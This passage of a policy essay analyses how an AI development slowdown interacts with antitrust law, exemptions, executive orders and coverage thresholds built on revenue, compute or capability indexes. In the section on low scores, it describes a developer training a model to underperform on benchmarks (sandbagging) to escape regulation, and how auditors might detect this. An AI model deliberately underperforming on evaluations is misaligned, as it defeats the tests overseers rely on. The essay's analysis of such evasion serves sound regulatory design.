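| Mutual auditor | Each developer, to the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
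| Pausing requirements | Nobody; the law imposes a duty | A regulator | A regulator | None |

Voluntary pausing is lawful because section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A developer may stop work because a rival has stopped, and courts do not treat such parallel behavior by itself as a conspiracy. Alaga and Schuett regard voluntary pausing as the weakest version, since nothing forces a developer to keep its word when a profitable model is ready.

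They favor the mutual auditor, which they place near the "sweet spot" between what is desirable and what is feasible. They also suspect that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, though they say they are not antitrust experts. Felstead is less hopeful, because if A's failed test obliges B to stop work, A's conduct reduces B's output, whoever the contract is with. His caution seems right. Courts have found agreements among rivals who each signed with the same middleman, most famously when five book publishers made deals with Apple that raised the price of e-books. An independent auditor with objective tests would still help, because it would give the developers a respectable argument for being judged under the rule of reason.

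Whichever version the companies choose, stronger protections against cheating make a pause more vulnerable in court. B will pause only if it is confident that A has also paused, so it wants to know what starts and ends the pause, and it wants inspections and a penalty for cheating. In its June essay on self-improving AI, Anthropic similarly wrote that a credible pause must specify its trigger, the condition for lifting it, and who adjudicates. A price-fixing cartel needs these things too, because each member gains by cheating on the others. Each of them is also evidence that the members have an agreement, and a written contract would show the plaintiff its terms.

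Embedded evaluators show where the line between independent decisions and collusion might fall. Anthropic chose on its own to accept them. If they publish their findings, each developer can decide for itself how to respond. But they do the job of a cartel's inspectors if they report to rival developers who have promised to stop when any one of them fails a test, even if everyone sincerely wants safety.

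Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that a leader could dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors, and that a laggard might trigger one to catch up. They rely on transparent testing and whistleblowers to prevent this. The effect of a pause also depends on which models count as "similar", which they leave open. If A's 100-point model fails and the definition includes models down to 70 points, B has to stop as well, although it is six months away from building anything like the model that failed. They would also ask participants not to publish the weights of frontier models, because nobody can withdraw a published model. A challenger whose whole business is open-weight models could join only by giving up that business.

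### The carmakers and pollution controls

The US government has sued companies for agreeing on the pace of a technology. In January 1969 the Justice Department filed a civil suit in Los Angeles against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department alleged that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing and installing devices that reduce air pollution from cars. It alleged that they shared patents on these devices without charge, agreed not to seek publicity for getting ahead of one another, and agreed to install new devices only on a common date.

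One of these devices sent fumes from the crankcase back into the engine to be burned. According to the complaint, the carmakers could have fitted it to cars nationwide in the 1962 model year but agreed to wait until 1963. In 1964 they told California that devices for exhaust fumes could not be ready before the 1967 models. That June the state certified four exhaust devices from independent manufacturers, which made such devices compulsory on 1966 models under California law. Within weeks the carmakers announced they could meet the earlier date with devices of their own.

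The companies settled in the fall of 1969 without admitting anything, under a decree that barred them from making such agreements again. There was no trial, so the complaint's allegations were never proven, but the California episode is on the public record. The carmakers knew far more about engines than the state did, and officials had no good way to test their claim that the work would take until 1967. Outsiders with a working product showed that the claim was false. If an AI slowdown also stops outsiders, a regulator will have nobody to check what the leading developers say is feasible.

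The parallel with AI is imperfect, since the carmakers were delaying a safety measure and the AI developers would be delaying a possible hazard. But the carmakers also presented their patent pool as public-spirited cooperation on a shared problem. A court can't easily distinguish the two kinds of agreement by their terms, because in both, competitors set a date before which none of them will offer customers something better.

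### The dispute over an exemption in 2026

When Amodei proposed in September that frontier developers coordinate, he knew that antitrust law might prevent it. He wrote that the government should mediate the talks "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). That waiver would let the companies discuss common limits on their rate of progress, but his plan would require much more than that, because they would also have to agree on the limits.

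Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption was mostly about steps each company can take alone, such as taking in outside evaluators, so it is less of a disagreement than it sounds. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, also thought the companies had more room to act than the debate implied. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he pointed to several existing routes for joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

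The first lawsuit came on September 18, six days after the essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in federal court in northern California, on behalf of all such subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through the public exchange on the day of the essay, and that this would make their subscriptions worth less. They object to the "shortcut" of private collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for rules or even for an exemption.

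The claim looks weak on the public facts. To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, and "Dario is right" is little evidence of one. The complaint also cites the July staff statement, but that was an appeal to the government, and the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together even for laws that would hurt their rivals. Six days after the essay, the plaintiffs would also have struggled to name a model that subscribers had failed to receive.

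However, public statements still carry some legal risk. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to offer the company's only rival a truce. The rival had not accepted, but the FTC relied on a different statute, which covers invitations to collude as well as completed agreements.

Felstead's point about what a company's own lawyers will advise holds even if the lawsuit is weak, because a losing defendant pays three times the damage and any member of a conspiracy can be liable for the whole sum. If A and B agree to pause and a jury finds that their customers overpaid by 5%, the damage on their combined revenue of $41 billion is about $2 billion, or $6 billion after trebling. That is two months' revenue for A and six years' revenue for B. A challenger that joins a safety agreement therefore takes a much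 larger legal risk, relative to its revenue, than the leader does.

Officials were skeptical of the request for an exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. A month earlier, he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the larger risks were in chips, power and construction (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). If he is right, an exemption would weaken competition in the part of the AI industry where it works best. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which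 he would agree to an exemption, because the companies could use it to collude.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. According to Law360, they wanted a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than a waiver allowing them to hold conversations. The administration called the request "moat-digging", an accusation that the companies were trying to entrench themselves.

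Most of the antitrust specialists on a U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel also opposed an exemption, though for calmer reasons, and welcomed guidance from the agencies. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which the business lobby published in November, contains their anonymous answers on whether a joint slowdown needs special protection. One warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought that even guidance must avoid trading competition against safety, because of the *Professional Engineers* decision. A third had given up on cooperation between companies and wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives did not favor safety. The Chamber picked the panel and gave no tally, so the answers are more useful for their reasoning than as a measure of expert opinion.

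### Unilateral action and agency guidance

A slowdown that binds only the leaders helps every developer behind them. Suppose A, at 100 points, voluntarily halves its pace to 2 points a month, while B and C continue at 4 points a month from 76 and 52. B catches up in 12 months and C in 24. Without the slowdown, the gaps would never close. Unilateral action is therefore the legal form that helps challengers most, and it raises no antitrust problem. But A will not slow down very much, because doing so lets its challengers catch up.

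An agreement between A and its nearest rivals would have the same effect on outsiders if it restricted only its members. But as outsiders gained on them, the members would want a way to slow the outsiders too. The big tobacco companies were in this position in 1998, when they needed the small ones to pay as well. Most of the danger to challengers comes from this attempt to extend the agreement to them. Alaga and Schuett warn developers not to retaliate against companies that stay out of a pause, but they also suggest that cloud providers could enforce pauses by restricting access to computing power. If C rents its 5 units from a cloud company that is also A's main investor, such a restriction could close C down.

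Under ordinary antitrust law, C can sue over a boycott, and agency guidance would leave that right in place. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented, and Felstead took that as a sign that the FTC might want new ones. By the end of June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect joint safety work. In mid-November the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance.

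Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. The department normally publishes the request along with its reply, so B and C could at least read the leaders' plan. One of the Chamber's experts stressed that the reply must be prompt. But letters and guidelines describe only what federal enforcers intend to do. They don't bind state attorneys general, and they would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing. Companies could reasonably rely on them when sharing test results and accident reports, but a careful lawyer would not rely on them for a pause.

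### A supervised exemption

Only Congress can give companies firm protection from private suits, and it has done so before for limited purposes. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research projects by the rule of reason and award ordinary instead of triple damages, but the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions tied to a specific danger, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

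A bill with broader terms, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is already before Congress. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced it on July 23, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. A similar amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) dates from June. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill. The sponsors' announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), presents the Senate bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage and lists Google and several AI safety groups among its supporters.

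The bill's text covers much more than espionage. One part protects companies that exchange information about AI security risks. The other protects agreements to delay or limit the development, training, release or use of AI, if their only purpose is to reduce such risks. The listed risks include loss of human control and AI that improves itself, so the bill could cover most of what Amodei proposed. Companies must first notify the Justice Department in writing, but they don't need its approval. If sued, they must prove that they acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose.

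That burden of proof is a real safeguard, but others are weaker than the sponsors suggest. Their announcement says that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts, but the relevant clause refers only to the part of the bill on exchanging information, not to agreements to delay. If companies agreed to pause and to deny computing power to anyone who refused, they would still have to show a pure security purpose, but no express ban on boycotts would apply. The notices must be kept secret, so B and C might never learn that an agreement existed. The Attorney General can seek an injunction if the companies fail to prove their purpose or if the agreement would probably increase security risks overall, but harm to competitors is not a separate ground.

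The older Defense Production Act provides for closer supervision. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors and gives those who comply a defense against antitrust suits. Before the agreement takes effect, the Attorney General must consult the FTC's chairman, then find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not serve the purpose, and publish that finding. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Congress designed the act to get things made, so using it to stop companies from making something would stretch its purpose. But the Senate bill would benefit from requiring a similar published finding, because challengers could then contest it.

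### Executive discretion

The government can also slow a developer without an agreement among companies or a new law. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give federal agencies access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice, although the executive order says it does not require licenses. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026),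 the proposed vetting left some in the industry longing for the kind of regulation they had under President Biden.

An order of this kind creates no antitrust risk, since the developer is obeying the government. It can also work within days, which no statute can. In June, one fell on Anthropic, a leader, and its competitors faced less competition for 19 days. Such orders can still harm challengers. A developer with A's revenue can wait out 19 days without its best model, but C has no other product to sell. C also can't tell investors what test its first model will have to pass if officials have not published one. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Secret criteria give companies with good contacts in Washington an advantage unrelated to the safety of their models, and the leaders are likely to have the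 better contacts.

### A statute

Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution. If a law requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold, those who stop are obeying the law and haven't conspired with each other. Alaga and Schuett also want pausing to become a legal duty eventually, because only a regulator can compel unwilling developers and because the decision belongs with a democratic government. They concede that legislation is slow and that developers may lobby to weaken it. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, also wanted Congress to act. When AI leaders signed a "constitution" for policing themselves, she called earlier self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Amodei himself had moved toward legislation by November, when his second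 essay sketched a law.

A statute is risky for a challenger like C because, unlike an agreement, C can't opt out of it. C also can't rely on antitrust law for protection, because the leaders are allowed to lobby together for terms that suit them, and companies that follow a binding rule have a complete defense. The tobacco settlement survived its court challenge partly for this reason.

In exchange, a law gives C procedural rights that the other forms do not. When a federal agency writes rules under a statute, it must normally publish a draft, answer serious objections and give reasons that can survive a challenge in court. B and C would have no such rights against a contract between their competitors, a secret notice to the Justice Department or a telephone call from an official. These rights matter most if the agency sets the limit itself. If Congress lets the leading developers negotiate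 the limit and then makes it binding on everybody, challengers lose the protection of antitrust law and gain very little in return.

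## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A statute that limits the pace of AI development also needs a coverage threshold, the test that decides which developers and models it applies to. Lawmakers can list companies by name, or they can base the threshold on a developer's revenue, the cost of training a model, the compute used to train it, or what the finished model can do. Existing laws with such thresholds mostly require disclosure and safety plans, so a badly placed one means some extra paperwork for a company. Under a slowdown, it could stop a challenger from building its next model or leave a dangerous model unrestricted.

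### Company names, revenue and training cost

A government can act fastest by naming companies. The Commerce Department did more or less that in June, when its order applied to Anthropic alone. A list can't catch a startup by accident, and officials don't have to measure anything. But it goes out of date as soon as an unlisted company reaches the frontier, and an official can use it to punish a company for unrelated reasons. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals the forecasting group published soon after the July staff statement, cites equal treatment of every frontier company as an advantage of numerical limits on compute. The European Union's AI Act allows naming under stricter conditions. Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission can designate a model as posing "systemic risk", but it has to apply criteria listed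 in an annex to the Act.

The California law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) uses compute and revenue to define two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. But every frontier developer, even one with no revenue, must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Amodei therefore slightly overstated the exemption when he wrote in his August post that the law completely exempts companies below the revenue line.

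Revenue is easy to check and is a fair guide to who can afford compliance, but a test based on it takes effect a year late. A developer growing as fast as Anthropic did in 2026 could go from annualized revenue of $400 million in December to $2.8 billion in August and still fall below SB 53's revenue threshold until the following January.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have used both compute and training cost to decide which models it covered. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The cost condition stops coverage from spreading as chips get cheaper. Once 10^26 operations cost $30 million, a challenger could train a model of that size without being covered. That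 helps challengers, but the lower cost doesn't make the model any safer. The bill also let developers estimate the cost themselves, requiring only that the estimate be reasonable.

### Why compute is a weakening proxy

Compute has practical advantages over the other tests. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and an outsider can check the figure against chips and power bills. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from January 2027, and to aim for tests that are simple, verifiable by outsiders and usable before training. Compute does well on all three criteria. Anthropic's plan for mandatory safety testing, which Amodei described in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, also starts from a compute threshold.

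Training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's capability because the relation between the two keeps changing. If Anson Ho and his colleagues are right that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, performance that took 10^26 operations when SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024 would have taken about 10^25 by May 2026.

Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every major AI regulation assumed that progress came from ever larger pretraining runs, the first stage of training. Companies were turning instead to "reasoning" models, which use extra compute to work through a problem when a user asks a question. Epoch AI has since found that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year on its capability index, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Compute tests can capture some of these gains,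 since SB 53 counts later training as well as the first run, but they leave out the compute that a model uses while answering. Distillation, in which a model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one, further weakens the link between training compute and capability.

The EU's lower threshold, 10^25 operations, is covering more and more models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Act requires the Commission to update the figure when necessary, and experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but it had not committed to a change. The figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 27. A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover too many models while missing dangerous ones.

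The EU softens its numerical threshold by treating it as a presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer above the threshold can try to show from its model's actual capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk. A model below the threshold can still be covered on its capabilities alone. Caputo doubted that this flexibility would matter much in practice, because the EU's AI Office can't evaluate every model and will rely on the one clear-cut measure it has.

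### How a capability index works

A capability test avoids these problems if somebody can measure capability well enough. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams.

Each model has a capability *m*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *d* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The score that a model should get is

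1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*m* − *d*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the same two models should score 39% and 59%. Epoch's software fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to the known results, so it can compare two models even if they were tested on mostly different benchmarks. It also gives a range of plausible capability values for each model.

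The scale is arbitrary and has no upper limit. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those two. A legal threshold of 160 would be above GPT-5 by half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That distance doesn't show whether a model can help to build a weapon, so someone would have to work out separately what models at 160 can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, suggests using the index to detect sudden accelerations in progress, which may suit a regulator better.

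A single capability score also hides differences that matter for a slowdown. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but on software engineering Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A threshold of 165 would cover only Astra if it used the overall score and only Fable if it used the software score. For concerns about AI speeding up AI research, the software score is probably more relevant, and AI Futures Project suggests weighting the index toward risky capabilities of that kind.

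High scores don't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave tasks from Epoch's office to six models, including the two at the top of the index. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Three developers under five tests

Suppose A's newest model took 10^27 operations and $1 billion to train, and B's took 2 × 10^26 operations and $200 million. C has leapt from 52 points to 90 by training a small model on the outputs of A's, using 8 × 10^24 operations and $8 million. (These scores are on the invented scale from earlier and have nothing to do with Epoch's.)

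| Test | Line | A, score 100 | B, score 76 | C, score 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named companies | A and B on the list | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| Revenue | $500 million | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| Training cost | $100 million | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| Training compute | 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| Measured capability | 85 points | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

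The first four tests restrict B, whose model is the weakest of the three, and miss C, whose model is nearly as good as A's. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would also miss C, unless the Commission designated C's model or tested it and found high capabilities.

New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, came close to covering this case. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, and models distilled from them at a compute cost of more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. C's $8 million model would have qualified, but the act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total, so C itself would have been exempt unless it had passed that figure.

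Hochul had complained that the bill put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that bring the act into line with California's law and take effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced the test based on total compute spending with California's $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The new definitions in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* no longer mention distillation, so C's model isn't a frontier model under New York law.

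### A fixed level or a moving one

Lawmakers who choose a capability test can set a fixed threshold or one that moves with the best model. Suppose they fix it at 160 on Epoch's index when the leader is at 166 and a challenger is at 158. If the challenger gains 14 points a year, it will cross the threshold in less than two months. Covering the challenger is right if models above 160 are dangerous whoever builds them, but not if the purpose is to hold back only the leaders.

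A moving line might cover every model within 10 points of the best. This is close to what Amodei said Anthropic wanted, to slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". If the rule limits covered developers to 2 points a month, half the normal pace, A goes from 100 to 114 in seven months, while B, not yet covered, goes from 76 to 104. The gap has narrowed from 24 points to 10, but the rule now slows B too, so B stays 10 points behind for as long as the rule lasts. If lawmakers restricted only the best developer, B would draw level in month 12, but every developer would have a reason to stay just behind the leader, or to appear to be behind.

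A moving line also creates uncertainty. B can't know before training whether its next model will be covered, because that depends on what A has built, perhaps in secret. The regulator therefore needs to see the scores of A's unreleased models. And once A passes 100 points, C's model at 90 is no longer covered, although it is as dangerous as before. A single line can't track both danger and market position, which suggests using two despite the added complexity, with a fixed line for safety requirements and a moving one for the limit on pace.

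### Low scores, split companies and noise

Developers normally want high scores. Epoch AI warns that some optimize their models for particular benchmarks, and that developers of open-weight models may do so more aggressively. A coverage threshold gives developers a reason to seek low scores. C could train its model to fail some of the questions it can answer, known as sandbagging, and report 84 points instead of 90.

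AI Futures Project thinks regulators could probably detect whether a company had trained its model to underperform on tests. Testers can give the model a little extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and AI auditors can search the company's research records for signs of the deception. Both methods need access to the company. Commercial pressure helps a little, since a company can't easily tell customers that its model is excellent while telling the regulator that it is mediocre, but that pressure doesn't apply to models the company uses only internally.

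The choice of tests affects which models are covered even if everyone is honest. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that the open ones trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't study in advance. A regulator that used only public tests would bring open-weight challengers under the rule too early. The index can also miss specialized models. A model built only for hacking might get a low general score, or no score if it has fewer than the four usable results Epoch requires. Epoch publishes a separate index for cybersecurity, which a law could use in the same way.

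Companies could also avoid coverage by splitting up. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so a company can't escape the revenue threshold by moving its model into a small subsidiary. But an affiliate has to be under common control, so an independent partner with a supply contract wouldn't count. The compute test has a larger gap, because a frontier developer must itself have used 10^26 operations and the rule on affiliates mentions only revenue. Read literally, the law would let one company train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another finish it with as many again, and neither would be a frontier developer. SB 1047 closed part of the gap by treating anyone who spent at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model as the developer of a new one. A capability test avoids the problem because the finished model gets the same score however many companies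 built it.

Noise in the scores is harder to deal with. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. A line at 146 would fall within both intervals. Gemini's interval is nearly 5 points wide, or four months of progress at the recent pace. A law could cover a model only when its whole interval is above the line, but that would let some dangerous models through. Or it could cover a model when any part of its interval is above the line, which would probably hurt challengers, because a model with few test results tends to have a wide interval. More tests near the line would narrow the interval, but somebody would have to pay for them.

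Epoch also recalculates all scores as new results arrive, so a model can cross a legal threshold without changing. Lee's article gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166. Epoch also changed its statistical method in 2026 to get better estimates of uncertainty (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). A law could freeze one version of the index, but developers would then learn its tests and the best models would soon score close to 100% on them, so the regulator would need to replace the tests anyway.

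### Models that already exist

A ceiling on capability may be lower than the best model already on sale. Lawmakers would then be tempted to add an existing-model exemption, which lets models built before the slowdown stay in use while similar new ones are barred, because withdrawing existing models would disrupt the businesses that depend on them. When the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, the British government began to assess how much losing American models would damage its economy, according to a report cited by Kahn.

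Suppose the ceiling is 90 and A's model, at 100, is exempt. C is already at the ceiling and must stop immediately. B, which gains 4 points a month, must stop when it reaches the ceiling in three and a half months. Neither may match a model that A is free to sell. If the ceiling lasts a year and normal progress then resumes, both reach 100 in month 14.5. Without the ceiling, C would have reached it in month 2.5 and B in month 6. The delay comes entirely from setting the ceiling ten points below the exempt model, since a ceiling of 100 would have let both catch up on time.

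| Repair | What it does for B and C | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the ceiling to 100 | They can match A | Three developers may have models above the level that lawmakers considered safe |
| Withdraw A's model | They compete with A at 90 | A's customers lose a product, and A loses much of its revenue |
| Let anyone match A's model after passing the same safety tests | They can match A once they pass | Testing takes time and money, and the number of powerful models grows |
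| End the exemption after six months | A's advantage ends about when B would have caught up | Customers have to switch, and A keeps the market to itself until then |

The third repair is the easiest to justify. If a model at 100 is tolerable from A under certain safeguards, it should be tolerable from B under the same ones, and if it is intolerable, A shouldn't be selling it. A serious objection is that danger grows with the number of developers, since each has its own weights that thieves could steal. But this argument would justify protecting whichever developer happened to be first, so a regulator should have to support it with evidence before relying on it.

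Whichever repair lawmakers choose, they should set the cutoff date before the bill's publication. If the exemption instead applies to models that exist when the law takes effect, A will hurry to finish a better one while the legislature is still debating. The exemption should also exclude models that A has trained but never released, or A could release a model at 110 in the middle of the slowdown.

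### Whether to exempt small developers

The main argument for exempting small developers is that it makes entering the market easier. They can least afford compliance and are the most likely source of future competition. Exempting them also adds little risk while they remain far behind. SB 53's findings express a wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Amodei goes further and counts the help to challengers, including those that publish open weights, as a benefit of pacing only the best models.

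However, how dangerous a model is depends on its capability, and a company's size is a poor guide to that. Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, writing in his veto letter that "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" (quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*). His point was sound, but it was an argument for a different threshold, and his veto left the large models unregulated as well. A year later, the California legislature conceded the point in another of SB 53's findings, which states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in the future pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

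With C at 90 points, that future has arrived. Exempting small developers would let C pass 100 while A stayed at its current level, and A or its investors could invest in C and share in the result. C would also have a reason to stay small, as small cigarette makers did under the 1998 tobacco settlement.

Both sides have a point, but about different duties. It is sensible to use size to decide who pays and how much paperwork a developer must do, and capability to decide whose models have to stop improving. The amended RAISE Act partly follows this approach. Under the New York State Senate text, large frontier developers share the operating costs of the state office that administers the act. A slowdown could fund C's safety tests the same way. C would then avoid the $50 million bill but face the same ceiling as A. An exemption would let C pass that ceiling, which is the hardest part of an exemption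 to defend.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

If C publishes its weights, no threshold will stay effective for long, because others can train the model past the ceiling. A revenue test is particularly weak here, because a developer that gives its model away may earn very little from it.

An exemption for open weights would nevertheless help challengers, and open models' lag behind closed ones gives regulators some time. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, and Mantell and Stewart estimate six to seven months in cybersecurity. But the lag can shrink quickly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Kimi K3's developer published. A sensible compromise would apply the same capability threshold to open and closed models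 and exempt all models below it. Amodei similarly supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier.

A state can extend its law to foreign developers more easily than it can enforce that law against them. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so it could cover a Chinese model on a server in Manhattan. But New York would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American offices. It could act against the cloud companies that host the model instead, but much of the burden would then fall on American startups that rely on cheap open weights.

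The size of the American lead over China limits how long the United States could slow down alone. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. AI Futures Project puts the current lead at about 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that American companies discovered. Taking a year to close that lead implies that Chinese developers would move at between a third and two-thirds of their present speed. The one-year estimate is the group's untested judgment.

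The estimate also depends on whether existing models stay on sale. Chinese developers can keep distilling A's model as long as it is sold. Withdrawing it would slow them down, but it would also deprive C of the model it learned from. Cutting off access to the best models to protect the American lead therefore also protects A's lead over its American competitors.

Broad coverage can also hurt American challengers. If the law slows A, B and C equally but doesn't slow Chinese developers, B and C lose ground to foreign competitors without A's $40 billion in revenue to sustain them. If the law slows only models near the frontier, B can keep pace with the Chinese developers as they and B gain on A.

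## Choosing which activity to slow

Even a slowdown that covers the right developers can protect the leader if it restricts the wrong activity. Developers do research, train models, use those models to speed up further research, and sell access to them. A law could limit any of these. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals set out four options, starting with the easiest to enforce. The group focused mainly on the risk of AI taking control from humans and paid little attention to competition among American companies.

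### Sending all compute to customers

The easiest option is a temporary pause during which companies may use their compute only to answer outside customers' queries. Any compute left over must sit idle, so nobody can train a new model. AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap until a more flexible rule is ready. It admits that companies could generate training data early and save it for later, and that their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

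A could keep running its $40 billion business under this rule. C has no customers, so its 5 units would sit idle while it kept paying for them.

B's trouble would come from what A did with its freed compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a November proposal from the same group, gives the example of a developer that uses 19% of its compute to serve customers and 64% for capability research, meaning work that makes future models more capable. If A fits that pattern, the pause would raise its capacity for customers from 19 units to as many as 100. The extra 81 units would be four times B's total compute. To use them, A would have to cut its prices or give customers more for the same money. Customers would benefit, but B would have to match the offer with a weaker model. Moving compute from research to serving customers may do large companies little harm. Mark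 Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might do this anyway, according to *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026).

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The second option lets training resume on a small scale. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for improving their models. Auditors working inside each company would check these percentages. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because otherwise a friendly customer could run experiments for them.

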